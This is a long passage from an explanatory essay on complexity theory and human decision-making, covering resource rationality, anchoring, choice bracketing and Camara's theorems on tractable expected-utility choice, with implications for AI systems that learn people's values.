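When cognitive scientists use fixed-parameter tractability to argue that a theory is intractable even if a particular feature is small, they usually rely on a different assumption, that FPT ≠ W[1]. FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. W[1] contains FPT and plays much the same part in parameterized complexity theory as NP does in ordinary complexity theory, as Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh explain in *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis*.

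The clique problem, a typical hard problem in W[1], is to find k people in a crowd of n who all know each other. Among 1,000 people there are about 2.6 × 10^23 groups of ten, and the number of steps needed to check every group of k grows roughly as n^k. A fixed-parameter method would take f(k)·n^c steps, where the exponent c stays the same however large k is. Assuming FPT ≠ W[1] is equivalent to assuming that no such method exists.

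The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that FPT ≠ W[1]. If the hypothesis had been true, the exponent of n would have had to grow in proportion to k, so it could not have been constant. But no one has shown that FPT ≠ W[1] implies the hypothesis. The refutation of the hypothesis therefore removed a reason to believe that FPT ≠ W[1], but did not show that FPT = W[1]. No one has found a fixed-parameter method for the clique problem.

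One version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was equivalent to the claim that FPT differs from M[1], a class inside W[1]. That claim is now known to be false as well, so part of W[1] is easier than researchers expected. Even so, Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, treats FPT ≠ W[1] as sound enough to recover many of the lower bounds that used to depend on the hypothesis, and proves seven new ones.

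### How safe is the assumption that P and NP differ?

Most arguments for the tractable cognition thesis need only P ≠ NP, which the refutation leaves open. But it may affect how much we should trust the usual reasons for believing P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he believed several conjectures. One of his reasons for believing P ≠ NP was that many people had looked for fast methods and failed. He gave the same reason for the Exponential Time Hypothesis and for two conjectures about polynomial-time problems, and by November 2026 AI systems had refuted all three. Failed attempts by human experts are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed.

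Gasarch found another reason more compelling, and it applies only to P ≠ NP. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP, so if P = NP, thousands of apparently unrelated problems would all be easy. The two refuted conjectures about polynomial-time problems each concerned only 15 to 20 equivalent problems, and the improvements were tiny. In one case, the exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992.

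There is also new evidence for P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. Most researchers expected this result, though it doesn't settle whether P ≠ NP.

### What the Unique Games proof adds

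According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI proved a major hardness conjecture in the same month, the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version in Lean. The proof is relevant to the defence that people who cannot find the best answer can still get close to it.

A unique game is like a staff rota in which each rule links two workers and one worker's shift determines the other's, such as "Ben works the shift after Anna". If all the rules can be satisfied together, the rota is easy to fill in, because you can try each possible shift for Anna and follow the rules from there. Filling it in is much harder when a few of the rules have to be broken and no one knows which. The theorem implies that, with enough possible shifts, it is NP-hard to tell a rota in which 99% of the rules can be satisfied from one in which at most 1% can. The same is true for percentages even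 closer to 100 and 0.

Researchers had already worked out what would follow from the conjecture for more familiar problems. One is how a party host can leave out as few people as possible so that no two guests have quarrelled. She can go down the list of quarrels and, whenever both people are still invited, drop both. Any solution has to drop at least one of each such pair, so she leaves out at most twice as many people as necessary. The theorem implies that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed factor below 2, such as 1.99, unless P = NP. In 2016, Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* still listed this limit among the results that depended on unproved conjectures stronger than P ≠ NP.

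Earlier proofs had shown that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee the host an answer within 10% of the best on every list of quarrels. After the Unique Games proof, a theorist who assumes only that the host always leaves out at most 1.9 times as many people as necessary is also assuming that P = NP. But fast methods can still get as close as anyone likes to the best value in a knapsack problem, just as they can for tours on a flat page. The theorem also concerns only worst cases, so a host with eight friends may do well.

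### Two kinds of evidence for a rationality model

A proof could settle whether P = NP, either way, without changing how well people do in the experiments. A proof that P ≠ NP would not make anyone worse at drawing tours. Suppose instead that someone proved P = NP with a method that takes n^100 steps. For a knapsack of twelve items, that would be about 10^108 steps, compared with 4,096 sets to check one by one. The theoretical case against perfect choice would no longer hold, but people would still fail to find the best set.

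Hardness theorems are most useful to someone building a rationality model as evidence against very general claims, such as the claim that a shopper finds the best basket whatever the goods and prices. They cannot establish how many goods it takes before she starts making mistakes, or what she will buy when she does. That requires experiments with people, on problems of the size and kind the model is meant to cover.

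## Resource rationality as the best use of limited thinking

People often miss the best answer even with a dozen items to choose from, so an observer who wants to learn from their choices needs to know how they make them. One hypothesis, resource rationality, is that people use the mental strategies that best balance the quality of their decisions against the time and effort of thinking. If this is true, an observer who knows how much time and effort thinking takes a particular person can work out which strategy she is likely to use and interpret her choices accordingly.

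### The formula

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best strategy for a person in a given situation, h*, roughly as follows:

h* = argmax over h in H of [ E(utility of the result of h) − E(cost of running h) ]

H is the set of strategies that her brain can run, E is an expected value, and "argmax" means the strategy that makes the expression in brackets largest. The result of a strategy is the decision or belief it leads to. A strategy's cost depends on how long it takes, how much of her mental capacity it ties up, and what else she could have done with that capacity.

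Suppose a person runs errands most days and minds a minute of thinking as much as a minute of walking. On average, her strategies cost her the following number of minutes:

| Strategy | Walking | Thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the nearest remaining shop | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Sketch two routes and take the shorter | 57 | 1 | 58 |
| Compare every route | 56 | 6 | 62 |

Sketching two routes is the resource-rational strategy. Comparing every route would save her one more minute of walking but take five more minutes of thought. If her bag were so heavy that a minute of walking was as bad as ten minutes of thinking, the totals would be 600, 571 and 566, and comparing every route would be best.

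Because these are averages, a resource-rational person can still do badly on a particular day. Suppose she found thinking so tiring that going to the nearest remaining shop was her best strategy overall. On the street with the baker, the chemist and the library, that strategy would make her walk 2 kilometres further than necessary, about 24 minutes. Lieder and Griffiths therefore reject attempts to refute resource rationality by pointing to individual mistakes. They also give a version of the formula for people who know little about their surroundings, in which the best strategy is the one that does best given the information those people have.

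### From "good enough" to the best program

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that theories of rational choice should account for the mind's limits. Choosing the best move in chess, for example, would mean considering about 10^120 possible continuations. He suggested that people instead take the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5 might take the second, because it always pays more than that, without looking at the other five.

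Simon did not provide a general formula for how good is good enough. In 1995, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave designers of AI systems a precise standard. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Some program always meets this standard, even if no program on the machine can choose perfectly.

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to people, treating the brain as the machine and mental strategies as its programs. A theorist can then derive satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 result that for some decisions in which gathering information uses resources, the best strategy is to satisfice, with a standard that adapts to the situation.

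### How it differs from a tractability limit

Resource rationality selects one strategy from those a person can use, while the tractable cognition thesis only rules strategies out. A model can satisfy either one without satisfying the other.

Someone who visits shops in alphabetical order is using a tractable strategy, because sorting names is quick. But the strategy is probably not resource-rational, because going to the nearest remaining shop takes no more thought and usually means less walking.

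A method may be the best use of a person's limited thinking without being tractable. Suppose a delivery driver makes the same eight stops every day and decides to check every possible round. There are 20,160, counting a round and its reverse as one, and at five seconds each they take him 28 hours. If the best round is five minutes shorter than any he could find with a shortcut, he recovers the search time in 336 working days. Checking every round may well be the best use of his effort, but it is not a polynomial-time method, and for 15 stops it would take him about 100,000 years. A theory that people check every round, however many stops there are, would therefore fail the test of tractability.

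A modeller can also arrive at an intractable theory by counting the resources people use to gather information but not those they use to think. Some economic models do this. They include, for example, the time it takes to visit shops and compare prices, which can make the best plan harder to find than in the original problem. Lieder and Griffiths therefore count the resources used in thinking and restrict H to strategies that a brain can run. The tractable cognition thesis can help to decide which strategies belong in H.

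### Anchoring as a reasonable place to stop

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to a number they started from. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune and asked volunteers whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number it landed on. The volunteers then estimated the percentage. Those who had seen a higher number gave higher estimates, although the number had nothing to do with the true percentage.

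Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, a paper with three co-authors, proposes that people stop adjusting their estimate when further adjustment would cost more than it gains. In his model, a person repeatedly considers a small random change to her current estimate. If the new number seems more plausible, she adopts it. If it seems half as plausible, she adopts it half the time. After enough steps her starting point no longer matters, but each step takes time, and later steps help less than earlier ones. Her average estimate after t adjustments is approximately

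a·r^t + x·(1 − r^t)

where a is the anchor, x is the correct value, and r is the fraction of the error that remains after each adjustment.

Americans guessing the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often start from its value at sea level, 100°C, and adjust downwards. The correct answer is about 70°C. Suppose each adjustment halves the error but takes time worth three points, and each degree of error loses the guesser one point.

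| Adjustments | Estimate (°C) | Cost of error | Cost of time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 85 | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 73.75 | 3.75 | 9 | 12.75 |
| 4 | 71.9 | 1.9 | 12 | 13.9 |

The total is lowest after three adjustments. A fourth would reduce the error by less than two degrees but add three points for time, so she should stop at about 74°C, which is still too close to 100. She should stop after two adjustments if the penalty for time were doubled, and after four if the penalty for error were doubled. She can't measure her error as she adjusts because she doesn't know the correct answer, so the model assumes that she makes the number of adjustments that works best on average for questions like this one.

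Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested the prediction about costs in an online game. Participants saw a bus timetable, examples of past delays and the time a traveller reached the stop, and predicted when he would board. They could lose points for errors, for time taken, for both or for neither. Among the 24 people whose data were analysed, the average adjustment was 58% of the distance from the starting guess to the correct value when only errors lost points, and 20% when only time did. It was about 43% when both lost points and 44% when neither did.

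The researchers estimated the starting guesses in that experiment from the pattern of errors. In a second experiment, with 43 people, they supplied the anchor by asking whether the traveller would leave before or after a certain time. Later anchors made predictions about two minutes later on average. People again adjusted most when only errors were penalised (44%) and least when only time was (25%).

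People clearly adjusted more when errors were penalised and less when time was, but they did not maximise their points. When only time was penalised, they would have earned the most by clicking at once, yet they still moved a fifth of the way towards the correct value. When only errors were penalised, they stopped well short of it, although thinking for longer would have lost them no points. They may have cared about being right for its own sake and been impatient to finish. A hundred points were worth one cent, so such motives could easily have outweighed the points. The model can accommodate these motives only by adding penalties that the experimenters did not set.

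Stopping early can produce other biases. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a similar model in which people who start from their own previous answer and stop too soon repeat it. An observer could mistake the repetition for a settled preference.

An observer who knows the anchor and the number of adjustments can correct for the bias. If someone started at 100, halved her error three times and answered 73.75, the corrected estimate is 70. But if the observer thinks she made only two adjustments, the corrected estimate is 65, which is further from the truth than her original answer. The same would be true of an anchored estimate of what a house is worth to her. The correction is useful only if the observer knows fairly accurately how much she thought.

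### Planning with a simplified picture

People can also save effort by leaving things out of the picture they plan with. Someone walking to the station doesn't think about every lamp post and parked car on the way. The cognitive scientist Mark Ho and his colleagues developed this idea in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022). They call it value-guided construal, a construal being a simplified picture of the situation. The value of a construal is

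V(c) = U(plan made with c) − C(c)

where U is how well the plan made with construal c works in the real world, and C is the cost of keeping the details of c in mind. In their experiments, people planned routes through mazes and reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were generally more aware of the obstacles that the model predicted they would include.

Suppose a woman is walking to the station. A street market on her usual route would delay her by ten minutes, roadworks would delay her by two, and a parade on the other side of town wouldn't delay her at all. Keeping any one of these in mind takes effort that she dislikes as much as a three-minute delay. The market is worth remembering because avoiding it saves her ten minutes, but the roadworks and the parade are not. So she plans a route round the market and is delayed by the roadworks. An observer who assumes that she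 planned with a complete map might conclude that she doesn't mind roadworks, when she actually left them out of her plan.

Lieder and Griffiths report similar results for other kinds of thinking. In one analysis of reasoning about causes, ignoring all but the one to three most relevant variables was often best. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, argues that many resource-rational models leave out this choice of what to consider. Modelers take the person's picture of the problem as given, work out the ideal answer, and then look for the way to approximate it that uses the fewest resources. But a simple rule that doesn't try to approximate the ideal answer can do better with the same resources.

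Choosing which details to leave out also takes work. If each of twenty details can be kept or left out, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible construals. A person who compared them all to find the best would do far more work than the simplification could save.

### Does the problem just move to evolution?

The same difficulty affects resource rationality as a whole. Finding the best strategy in H may be harder than making the decision itself. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve the formula. They believe that evolution, learning and childhood development have already produced a good strategy for most decisions, and that the person only has to use it.

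Patricia Rich and three colleagues examine this reply in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*. They describe evolution's task as a computational problem. The input is a set of situations, the possible actions, a measure of how good each action is in each situation, and a class of possible minds with the resources each needs to run. The task is to find a mind in that class whose actions are good enough on average and whose resource needs are below some limit.

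Rich and colleagues prove that finding a suitable resource-rational mind is NP-hard, by translating a known NP-hard problem into it. One example of the known problem is seating twelve guests at four tables of three, given a list of the trios willing to sit together. If a fast method could always find a suitable mind, it could also always find a seating plan, so no such method exists unless P equals NP. The researchers also argue that evolution, which combines random variation with selection, faces the same limits as any other computation. Asking for a mind that is merely good enough does not avoid the difficulty, because their definition already allows for that.

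By this measure, it is easy to evolve a mind that always looks for the perfect choice, because a short program that checks every option would do, even though the mind would be far too slow to use it. A mind that thinks quickly can therefore be harder to find than one that thinks too slowly to survive.

The proof undermines the assumption that evolution must have found nearly the best strategies, whatever the environment was like. It concerns the worst case, so it does not show that evolution failed to find good strategies for the situations our ancestors faced. Rich and her colleagues think it more plausible that evolution partly solved the problem of finding good strategies and left people able to put together their own in a world where most tasks are manageable.

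Lieder and Griffiths expect that people's strategies will not be perfectly resource-rational, since evolution and learning are limited too. In one line of research on planning that they describe, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, but their planning agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time. These results are encouraging for the theory as an account of how well people do. They are less helpful to an observer who needs to know which strategy someone used, because people can do nearly as well as the best strategy while thinking differently.

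### Reasoning that goes the wrong way

Limited thinking easily explains why people stop before they reach the right answer, but it's harder to see how it could make them move away from it. Mandelbaum and three colleagues raised this objection in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article.

One of their examples is belief polarisation, in which evidence against a belief makes people hold it more firmly. In a 1975 study, people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read a fake news report that archaeologists had found letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted to fraud. Those who rejected the report did not change their belief, but those who accepted it believed more strongly that Jesus was divine. By the rules of probability, they should have become less confident, since the letters would be evidence against his divinity. Someone short of time might give such evidence too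 little weight, but that would not make her more confident.

The other example involves lifting boxes. Box A weighs 250 grams, and boxes B and C, which look the same, weigh 30 grams each. People who lift A alone and then all three together say A alone felt heavier, although the stack weighs 310 grams.

Lieder and Griffiths suggest an explanation for the boxes, which is that people estimate an object's volume and density separately, pull each estimate towards what is typical, and multiply the two. Suppose someone judges the densities correctly but pulls her estimates of volume a fifth of the way towards a typical volume of two boxes. She then treats box A as 1.2 boxes' worth of material at 250 grams each, or 300 grams. She treats the stack as 2.8 boxes' worth at an average of 103 grams, or 289 grams. Box A therefore seems heavier to her than the stack, which is impossible, even though her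 estimates of volume and density were both sensible.

Their reply on belief polarisation is weaker. They cite published models in which polarisation is rational. According to Mandelbaum and colleagues, one of these models has people who see contrary evidence infer that its source is unreliable. This inference does not fit the readers who accepted the report about the letters. Perhaps those readers were protecting a belief that mattered to them, in which case their response is explained by what they wanted rather than by how much they could compute.

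Lieder and Griffiths allow for explanations of this kind. When behaviour departs from a model's predictions, they recommend revising the model's account of what people are trying to do, or finding out how people's strategies fall short. A psychologist who already knows what a participant wants can concentrate on the participant's strategies, but an observer who is trying to infer what the participant wants has to decide between the two explanations.

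### Choosing the costs to fit the behaviour

In the errands example, suppose a minute of thinking is as bad as c minutes of walking. Going to the nearest remaining shop is the best of the three strategies if c is above 3, sketching two routes is best if c is between 0.2 and 3, and comparing every route is best if c is below 0.2. A modeller who is free to choose c can therefore describe any of the three as resource-rational. With enough freedom to choose how bad thinking is, which strategies are available and what the goals are, the modeller could do the same for almost any behaviour.

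Several commentators on Lieder and Griffiths's article worried that modellers could assume whatever limits they like. Ma and Woodford noted that resource-rational models make widely differing assumptions about what is scarce, such as time, attention or memory, and that there is no principled way to choose between them. Lieder and Griffiths agree that identifying the limits is hard, because a poor decision might be due to a poor strategy, a scarce resource or both. But they deny that modellers are free to assume any limit, since they require each one to be supported by evidence or tested experimentally.

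Despite this flexibility, the theory makes some testable predictions. Whatever the exact costs, people should adjust an estimate more when the penalty for errors rises, and in the bus game they did. The theory also led researchers to a strategy that psychologists had not described before. A computer program searched for the best strategy for low-stakes bets in which one outcome was much more likely than the rest. It found this rule: check only what each bet pays if the most likely outcome occurs, and take the first bet that pays enough. A later experiment confirmed that people use this rule for just that kind of bet.

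Lieder and Griffiths also suggest that assuming people make the best use of their limited cognitive resources can help to identify those limits. Under this assumption, a modeller can infer the limits from people's behaviour. This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses, and Lieder and Griffiths describe the assumption as "a methodological device", not a claim that people are optimal. But the modeller then needs different data to test whether people are optimal, because he has already used the assumption to estimate their limits.

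Someone inferring preferences is in a worse position because she has one more unknown. For example, the person choosing between two paths may care little about the later reward or may find looking ahead too much effort. Both explanations are consistent with resource rationality, but they assume that thinking takes different amounts of effort. To tell them apart, the observer needs evidence about that effort besides the choice itself, such as how the person behaves with more time or when the later reward is easier to see.

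## What tractability implies about a person's preferences

Tractability leaves open many accounts of how people choose. Economists have instead asked what a person could prefer if she always chooses what she likes best and can do so in a reasonable time. If only some utility functions are easy to maximise, an observer might be able to ignore the rest.

The tractability requirement has implications that seem to conflict. It makes no detectable difference for ordinary shopping, but for people who make many risky decisions, it rules out most utility functions, including those that express ordinary caution about money.

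### An easy utility function for any shopping record

The standard theory of the consumer assumes that a shopper always finds her best basket. If she has a fixed budget and buys goods in whole units, she faces a version of the knapsack problem, and for some utility functions finding that basket is NP-hard. This seems to count against the theory, but economists see only what she buys. In *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics*, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011) proved that her purchases can never show that she solved an intractable problem. If some utility function fits a finite record of purchases, so does one that is easy to maximise. Their companion paper, *Complexity and economics* (2011), makes clear that this function is easy to maximise for every combination of prices and budget.

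A simple construction shows how this can be true for goods sold in whole units. Suppose the record covers two shopping trips:

| Trip | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Budget | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | $6 | 2 apples, 2 loaves |
| 2 | $2 | $2 | $6 | 3 apples |

On trip 1 she could have bought three apples for $3, so she must like the first basket more than the second. On trip 2 the first basket would have cost $8, so her choice of three apples does not contradict this.

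Now suppose her utility function ranks any basket with at least two apples and two loaves above any basket without them. Among the other baskets, it ranks any with at least three apples above any with fewer. Ties go to the basket with more apples, and then to the one with more loaves.

This function fits both trips and is easy to maximise at any prices. She works out what each recorded basket would cost, takes the highest-ranked one she can afford, and spends the rest of her money on as many apples as possible and then on loaves. With a hundred recorded trips and a thousand goods, she would price a hundred baskets and then go through the list of goods once. The only difficulty is ranking the recorded baskets so that each comes above those she could have bought instead. Leaving ties aside, such a ranking exists whenever any utility function fits the record.

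This function clearly doesn't describe her real tastes. If she had $100 on trip 1, she would maximize it by buying two loaves and 96 apples. It fits all her past choices, but it is useless for predicting what she will buy next or for choosing groceries for her.

### Many risky decisions at once

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, reached a very different conclusion about choices that involve risk. In Camara's model, a person makes n decisions, each with its own list of options, and can combine the options in any way. Every option is a gamble. An outcome is a list of n numbers, such as the income from each of n investments, and her utility function gives a value to each outcome as a whole. She maximises expected utility if she always picks the combination with the highest average value. To judge whether her choices are tractable, Camara measures the size of the problem by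 the length of a plain description of the options.

Fifty decisions with two options each take only 100 entries to describe, but there are about 10^15 ways to combine the options.

One kind of utility function makes the problem easy. A utility function is additively separable if it is a sum with one term for each decision:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Someone with such a function can make each of the fifty decisions separately, so she needs only fifty comparisons. Economists call it narrow choice bracketing when a person makes related decisions one at a time and ignores how they interact.

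Camara's first theorem concerns symmetric utility functions, where it doesn't matter which decision an amount comes from. Unless P = NP, a person who maximises expected utility with a symmetric utility function can have tractable choices only if that function is additively separable.

The proof turns a version of the invitation puzzle into a set of gambles. Each condition mentions two people, and the aim is to meet as many conditions as possible, which is also NP-hard. Take three conditions:

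- yes to Anna, or yes to Ben
- no to Anna, or yes to Ben
- no to Anna, or no to Ben

Now suppose a lottery picks one of these conditions at random. For each invitation, a player chooses between a "yes" ticket and a "no" ticket, and a ticket wins if the condition that comes up mentions it. The player wants at least one winning ticket and doesn't care about having more. If she holds "no to Anna" and "yes to Ben", she wins whichever condition comes up. If she holds "yes to Anna" and "yes to Ben", she loses if the third condition comes up. Her chance of winning equals the share of conditions her answers meet, so anyone who could always pick the best tickets could also solve the puzzle. Camara proves that a similar translation exists for every symmetric utility function that is not additively separable.

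The theorem implies that if a person cares only about her total income, an additively separable utility function must be linear in income. She would then be indifferent between a certain $100 and a 50% chance of $200, though most people are not.

A single choice can show that a person's utility function is not additively separable. Suppose a coin flip decides what two investments pay. The first plan pays $100 from one investment on heads and $100 from the other on tails. The second pays $100 from both on heads and nothing on tails. Each investment has an even chance of paying $100 under either plan, so anyone who values them separately is indifferent between the plans. A cautious person takes the first, which gives her $100 for certain. If her utility function is symmetric, this choice rules out additive separability, so unless P = NP, no tractable method would let her maximise expected utility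 in every set of decisions she might face.

In *Tractable Choice*, Camara answers the objection that the hard cases may be rare. Suppose a method takes a minute for 99% of inputs and a year for the rest. A sensible person would run it for a minute and, if it had not finished, settle for a decent option. Camara accepts that this may be reasonable, but it isn't expected-utility maximisation, which requires the best choice every time. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a cautious person who nearly always chooses well.

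### How often people bracket their choices

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to imagine facing two decisions at once. The first was between gaining $240 for certain (A) and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 (B). The second was between losing $750 for certain (C) and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 (D). Of the 150, 73% chose A and D, and only 3% chose B and C.

The combined gambles are:

| Combination | 25% chance | 75% chance |
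|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | gain $250 | lose $750 |

B and C together are $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another group the combined gambles, everyone chose the better one. An observer who assumed that the first group had compared all the combinations would have to conclude that most of its members wanted less money.

Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, ran three experiments to measure how common narrow bracketing, or considering each decision separately, is. Participants divided money between risky assets, divided money between other people, or shopped for goods whose value the experimenters had fixed. The choices of 40 to 43% of participants were consistent with narrow bracketing, and those of at most 16% were consistent with broad bracketing, or considering all the decisions together. A model that allows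 many different choices will fit more people by chance, so Ellis and Freeman also adjusted for how precise each model's predictions were. After this adjustment, narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants. In their working paper, broad bracketing best described 13%, and another 6% were in between.

The shopping experiment is especially useful for inferring preferences because the experimenters set the value of each basket. A private taste for certain goods therefore cannot explain why people ignored how their purchases interacted.

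The experiments also offer some support for Camara's symmetry assumption. In one part of the task with risky assets, 69 of the 99 participants divided their budget equally between two assets, according to Ellis and Freeman's online appendix.

These results show that people bracket, but not that they do it because the full problem is intractable. Tversky and Kahneman's two decisions have only four combinations, and comparing them takes only addition. Perhaps people bracket out of habit, which they learned because they usually face far too many decisions to consider together. They might also dislike even a little arithmetic, or not notice that the decisions are connected. A theory of preferences can also include bracketing without mentioning computation. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) starts from axioms about which gambles a person prefers, and in its theory someone who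 brackets is indifferent to how the outcomes in one bracket are correlated with those in another.

### Preferences in which some decisions interact

Symmetry is a reasonable assumption for income but not for groceries. Milk is worth more to someone who has cereal, and swapping the quantities of milk and napkins would matter to her. Without symmetry, tractable choice allows some interactions between decisions.

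In one of Camara's examples, a woman is deciding where to live and what to buy. Snow boots are worth more to her in Chicago than in Los Angeles, and petrol is worth more in Los Angeles. But once she has settled on a city, she can judge each product separately. With three cities and ten products that she can take or leave, there are 3,072 possible plans, but she doesn't have to consider them all. She can make a shopping list for each city, which takes 30 judgments, and then choose between the three cities with their lists. Camara calls this kind of planning dynamic choice bracketing.

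To describe how much interaction is allowed, Camara draws a dot for each decision and joins two dots if the decisions interact. He simplifies the drawing by deleting dots or by merging two joined dots into one that keeps the links of both. The Hadwiger number is the largest number of dots that can remain with every pair joined. In the cities example it is 2, however many products there are, because the products interact only with the city. If every decision interacts with every other, it is n, the number of decisions.

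A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of n, so that each doubling of the number of decisions adds at most a fixed amount to it. Camara gives an algorithm that maximises any such function in polynomial time, provided the function is easy to compute. The algorithm may use "advice", which is information prepared in advance for problems of a given size. The result does not rely on any unproved assumption.

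Camara's second theorem is the converse. If a person maximises expected utility and her choices are tractable, her utility function must be Hadwiger separable. The theorem assumes the non-uniform Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT takes exponential time even with advice. That assumption is now false, because Anthropic's algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time without any advice. The algorithm also refutes the ordinary version of the hypothesis.

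The proof shows how much of the theorem is lost. Camara proves that anyone who could maximise a utility function with Hadwiger number d could also solve invitation puzzles with d invitations, in time polynomial in n. If d is close to n, this method would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. But if d is only slightly larger than the logarithm of n, then n is almost exponential in d, and the method is only slightly faster than trying every set of answers. The Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out even such slight improvements, but the algorithms of October 2026 achieve them.

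A weaker version of the theorem still holds if we assume only that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time method, even with a polynomial amount of advice (NP ⊄ P/poly). The Hadwiger number then cannot grow as fast as any fixed power of n, such as the square root. For a million decisions, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20 and the square root is 1,000. The weaker theorem does not rule out a utility function whose Hadwiger number grows like the square of the logarithm, which would be about 400, but Camara's planning method is too slow for it.

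Most of this gap can probably be closed. Brunner and colleagues proposed a weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, as a replacement. If it holds even with advice, Camara's reasoning rules out any Hadwiger number that grows as fast as (log n)^1.1, which is very close to the original result. In a 2024 talk, two years before the refutation, Camara described tractable choices that satisfy the expected-utility axioms as "indistinguishable from choice bracketing". This still follows from P ≠ NP for symmetric preferences, but it is now slightly too strong for other preferences.

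### Why the two results are compatible

Echenique and colleagues found that tractability adds nothing to consumer theory. Camara asked a different question and found that tractability adds a great deal to the theory of risky choice.

A person can memorise the best choice from each menu in any finite set and use a quick rule for all the others. Camara points out that this is tractable, so tractability alone never conflicts with a finite record of choices. It restricts only how choices vary across an unlimited range of possible menus. Echenique and colleagues require only a utility function that fits the recorded purchases, and it can imply anything about other purchases. In Camara's model, one utility function has to describe what the person would choose from every menu, with any number of decisions.

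That does not quite explain the coin flip, where a single choice showed that a person was not maximising expected utility tractably. One choice was enough there because of symmetry. If two investments interact and all investments are alike, every pair interacts, however many there are. Without symmetry, a finite record can reveal interactions only among the decisions it covers. A utility function in which no other decisions matter would fit the record equally well, and its Hadwiger number would stop growing. So if a person's preferences need not be symmetric, no finite record can show that they are intractable, even in Camara's model.

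An observer inferring preferences usually wants to predict unrecorded choices, so Camara's question is more practical. But the answer depends on assumptions about how the person's values in new situations resemble those in old ones, and the observer cannot get these assumptions from the recorded choices.

### Choosing well without maximising expected utility

Camara's remaining theorem concerns a person whose real goal is intractable. Suppose a farmer has 98 fields, and each year has one of 100 equally likely weather patterns. She can sow one of two crops in each field. The common crop grows in two of the patterns, the same two for every field. The special crop grows in only one pattern, which is different for each field. She values a harvest at the square root of the number of fields that produce anything, because the first field's produce keeps her from starving and the rest matters less.

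If she considers each field separately, the common crop looks twice as good, so she sows it everywhere. In 2% of years all 98 fields produce, which is worth about 9.9 to her. In the other 98% she gets nothing, so her average is about 0.2.

A better method is to go through the fields in order and choose the crop that adds most to what she has already sown, ignoring later fields. Computer scientists call this a greedy algorithm. In the first field she sows the common crop. In the second, the special crop would raise her average by 0.01 and the common crop by 0.008, because the common crop grows only when she already has something to eat. She sows the special crop there and in every later field. Her average is now 0.99, the best possible and five times as high as before.

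Camara proves that for many goals, including this one, no tractable way of choosing that fits expected-utility theory can guarantee any fixed share of the best result as the number of decisions grows. A person who chooses in such a way must treat a large group of her decisions separately, and there are always some menus, like the farmer's, where she gets a poor result by doing so. With 9,998 fields and 10,000 weather patterns, judging each field separately would give the farmer only 2% of what the greedy method gives. The greedy method guarantees at least half of the best possible result, provided that more is never worse and that having more never makes further gains more valuable. But no continuous utility function describes its choices from every menu.

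A person with such a goal can therefore make choices that have any two of the following properties, but not all three: being tractable, fitting expected-utility theory, and being guaranteed to be reasonably good. This theorem assumes NP ⊄ P/poly, which the events of 2026 did not disprove. One step of the published proof relies on the second theorem, but the weaker version of that theorem that survives can be used instead. With that version, the guarantee still falls to zero as the number of decisions grows, but slightly more slowly.

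### What a learner can conclude

Suppose an AI system is learning a person's values and assumes that she maximises expected utility. It then has good reason to doubt any utility function that no one could maximise, and doing so could make its task much easier. Twenty yes-or-no decisions have over a million possible outcomes, and in general the system would have to find a value for each. If her utility function is additively separable, the system needs only twenty numbers, one for the difference that each decision makes. If the decisions interact only within five groups of four, it needs 75.

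The theorems do not guarantee such a saving. Hadwiger separability limits only how quickly interactions multiply as the number of decisions grows, so it is consistent with any pattern of interactions among twenty decisions. The learner would have to assume separately that interactions are few. That assumption may also be hard to check against the person's behaviour. *Testing for separability is hard* (2014) shows that deciding whether purchases fit separable preferences can be intractable.

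Ruling out intractable utility functions has a more serious problem. Camara distinguishes the goal a person has from the utility function that would explain her choices if she were maximising it exactly. His theorems restrict only the second. The farmer's goal is intractable to maximise in general, but she can still have it and pursue it fairly well. If she sowed the common crop in every field, a learner that had excluded intractable functions would infer that she values each field separately. It might then advise her to keep sowing that crop everywhere, although she goes hungry in 98 years out of 100.

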